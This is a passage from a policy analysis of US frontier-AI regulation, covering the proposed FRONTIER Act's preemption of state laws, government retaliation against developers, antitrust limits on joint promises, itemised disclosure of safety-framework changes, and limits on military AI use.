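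More recent proposals would replace the state rules with federal ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

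*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Trahan's office, presents the sponsors' argument that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill would also protect developers better against retaliation in one respect, since a federal official would find it hard to punish a company for obeying a federal law. It also does more than SB 53 to prevent vague promises. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a promise of "appropriate" tests might no longer be enough. Companies would have to publish their audit reports, with redactions, while the assessors of the very largest developers could see everything.

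The bill's weakness is its heavy reliance on the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. The department would license the assessors, write the rules, and have the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could misuse these powers. State officials don't answer to the president, so current laws at least spread enforcement among several governments. The bill would keep some of that independence by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue over breaches of the federal rules.

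It would also limit emergency orders. The department would have to state its reasons in writing, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the restriction. These would be improvements on the June order, which the government did not publish. According to the summary, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. But Commerce justified the June order by the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so it might still be able to issue a similar order under export control law.

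Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption clause and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection matters for private promises because employees are often the only people who both know about them and have no interest in hiding a breach. The June draft had included protection for employees who report violations of federal AI laws.

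State consumer protection law would probably remain in force, since the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. Florida, for example, could still sue OpenAI for misleading the public. The bill would not cover restrictions on how the military uses AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, as SB 53's does.

Congress had made little progress on any of this by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating another bill in September, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The state laws stand for now, but a developer writing a framework in 2026 can't be sure which government will enforce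 it in 2028.

### Promising together and going to court

Developers could also reduce the risk of retaliation without any new law by making the same promise at the same time. A joint promise can cover anything they agree on, and in principle this remedy best suits usage restrictions. If every leading developer had refused the any-lawful-use term in January 2026, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or do without the best models. Instead, xAI and OpenAI accepted it, which made Anthropic much easier to punish.

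Such an agreement would raise antitrust problems, though. Competitors who jointly refuse to sell to a customer except on certain terms come close to a boycott, and the chatbot subscribers' lawsuit shows that even public support for a slowdown can lead to a claim. Federal preemption of state AI laws would not change that risk.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption. The Congressional Record contains an amendment to the 2027 defence bill by Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". It begins by defining the antitrust laws, which suggests that it would protect some cooperation between companies. But Congress would be much more likely to protect companies that share information about hackers than companies that agree on what the military may do with a model.

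Court protection can in principle cover any promise a government punishes. Suppose developers could count on a court to reverse half of the damage. In the earlier example, ignoring private promises, the committed developer would then keep promising in public until the chance of punishment reached 70%, up from 35%, and the uncommitted one until it reached 20%, up from 10%. More developers would make promises, and the range of threats under which only a committed developer made them would be wider.

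Developers can't yet count on the courts to protect them from retaliation, because the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed, and the appeals court's ruling protects usage restrictions much less than advocacy. Preemption would not affect Anthropic's constitutional claims, which don't depend on state law.

Congress could settle part of the question more easily than the courts can. If it changed "any person" to "an adversary" in the 2018 supply chain law, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a developer whose terms it disliked, but would find it harder to label that developer a security risk.

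### Listing every change

Some of the quiet weakening of safety frameworks would be easy to expose. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong document to require, because it explains why a framework changed and readers also need to know what changed. A company could drop 20 commitments without naming any of them and write, perhaps truthfully, that it had simplified its framework to match international standards.

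A better rule would make developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Requiring a list format alone would not be enough. Accounts written as lists left eight percentage points fewer changes unidentified than accounts in ordinary prose, and with so few revisions that gap could easily be chance. The number of separate items mattered more, with longer lists leaving less out. Even a marked-up copy has limits, since it shows every edit but does not show which ones matter. For one small Anthropic revision, Zhu set aside the marked-up copy and found that the company's written summaries alone did not fully identify two of the five material changes.

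This remedy takes little work for a careful company, which must already know what it has changed. It also works whatever the reason for the change, so nobody has to prove that a developer was afraid of officials. A list would carry a small political risk, because it would show hostile officials exactly which limits a company had added. But officials could also find those limits by comparing the two versions, as can any patient outsider. The Midas Project, a non-profit, already records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

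Before requiring an itemised list of changes, California would have to define a material change, which SB 53 does not do. If the FRONTIER Act replaced the state laws, the Commerce Department would define the term for the whole country and could require the list in the same rule. Europe could add a list requirement to its code regardless of what Congress did. All three requirements would cover safety frameworks but not usage policies, so developers would have to list changes to those voluntarily. A list of changes to public documents would also not reveal changes to private contracts.

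### Limits on military use

A law could require the Pentagon to publish the usage terms in its AI contracts, with redactions for operational details. Outsiders would then know what each developer had agreed to and could see when the terms changed. They still couldn't check how the military used a model on a classified network, so someone with clearance, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, would have to do that. The drawback is that developers could no longer obtain limits that officials would accept only in private. There is no confirmed example of such a limit, but Google's leaked contract did contain terms that the public had good reason to want to read.

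Congress could also write the most important limits into law. A ban on feeding purchased personal data about Americans into AI systems for mass surveillance would apply to every supplier, so no developer would have to risk its business by insisting on that limit. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, so it should have little reason to object in principle, though it may well object to the wording.
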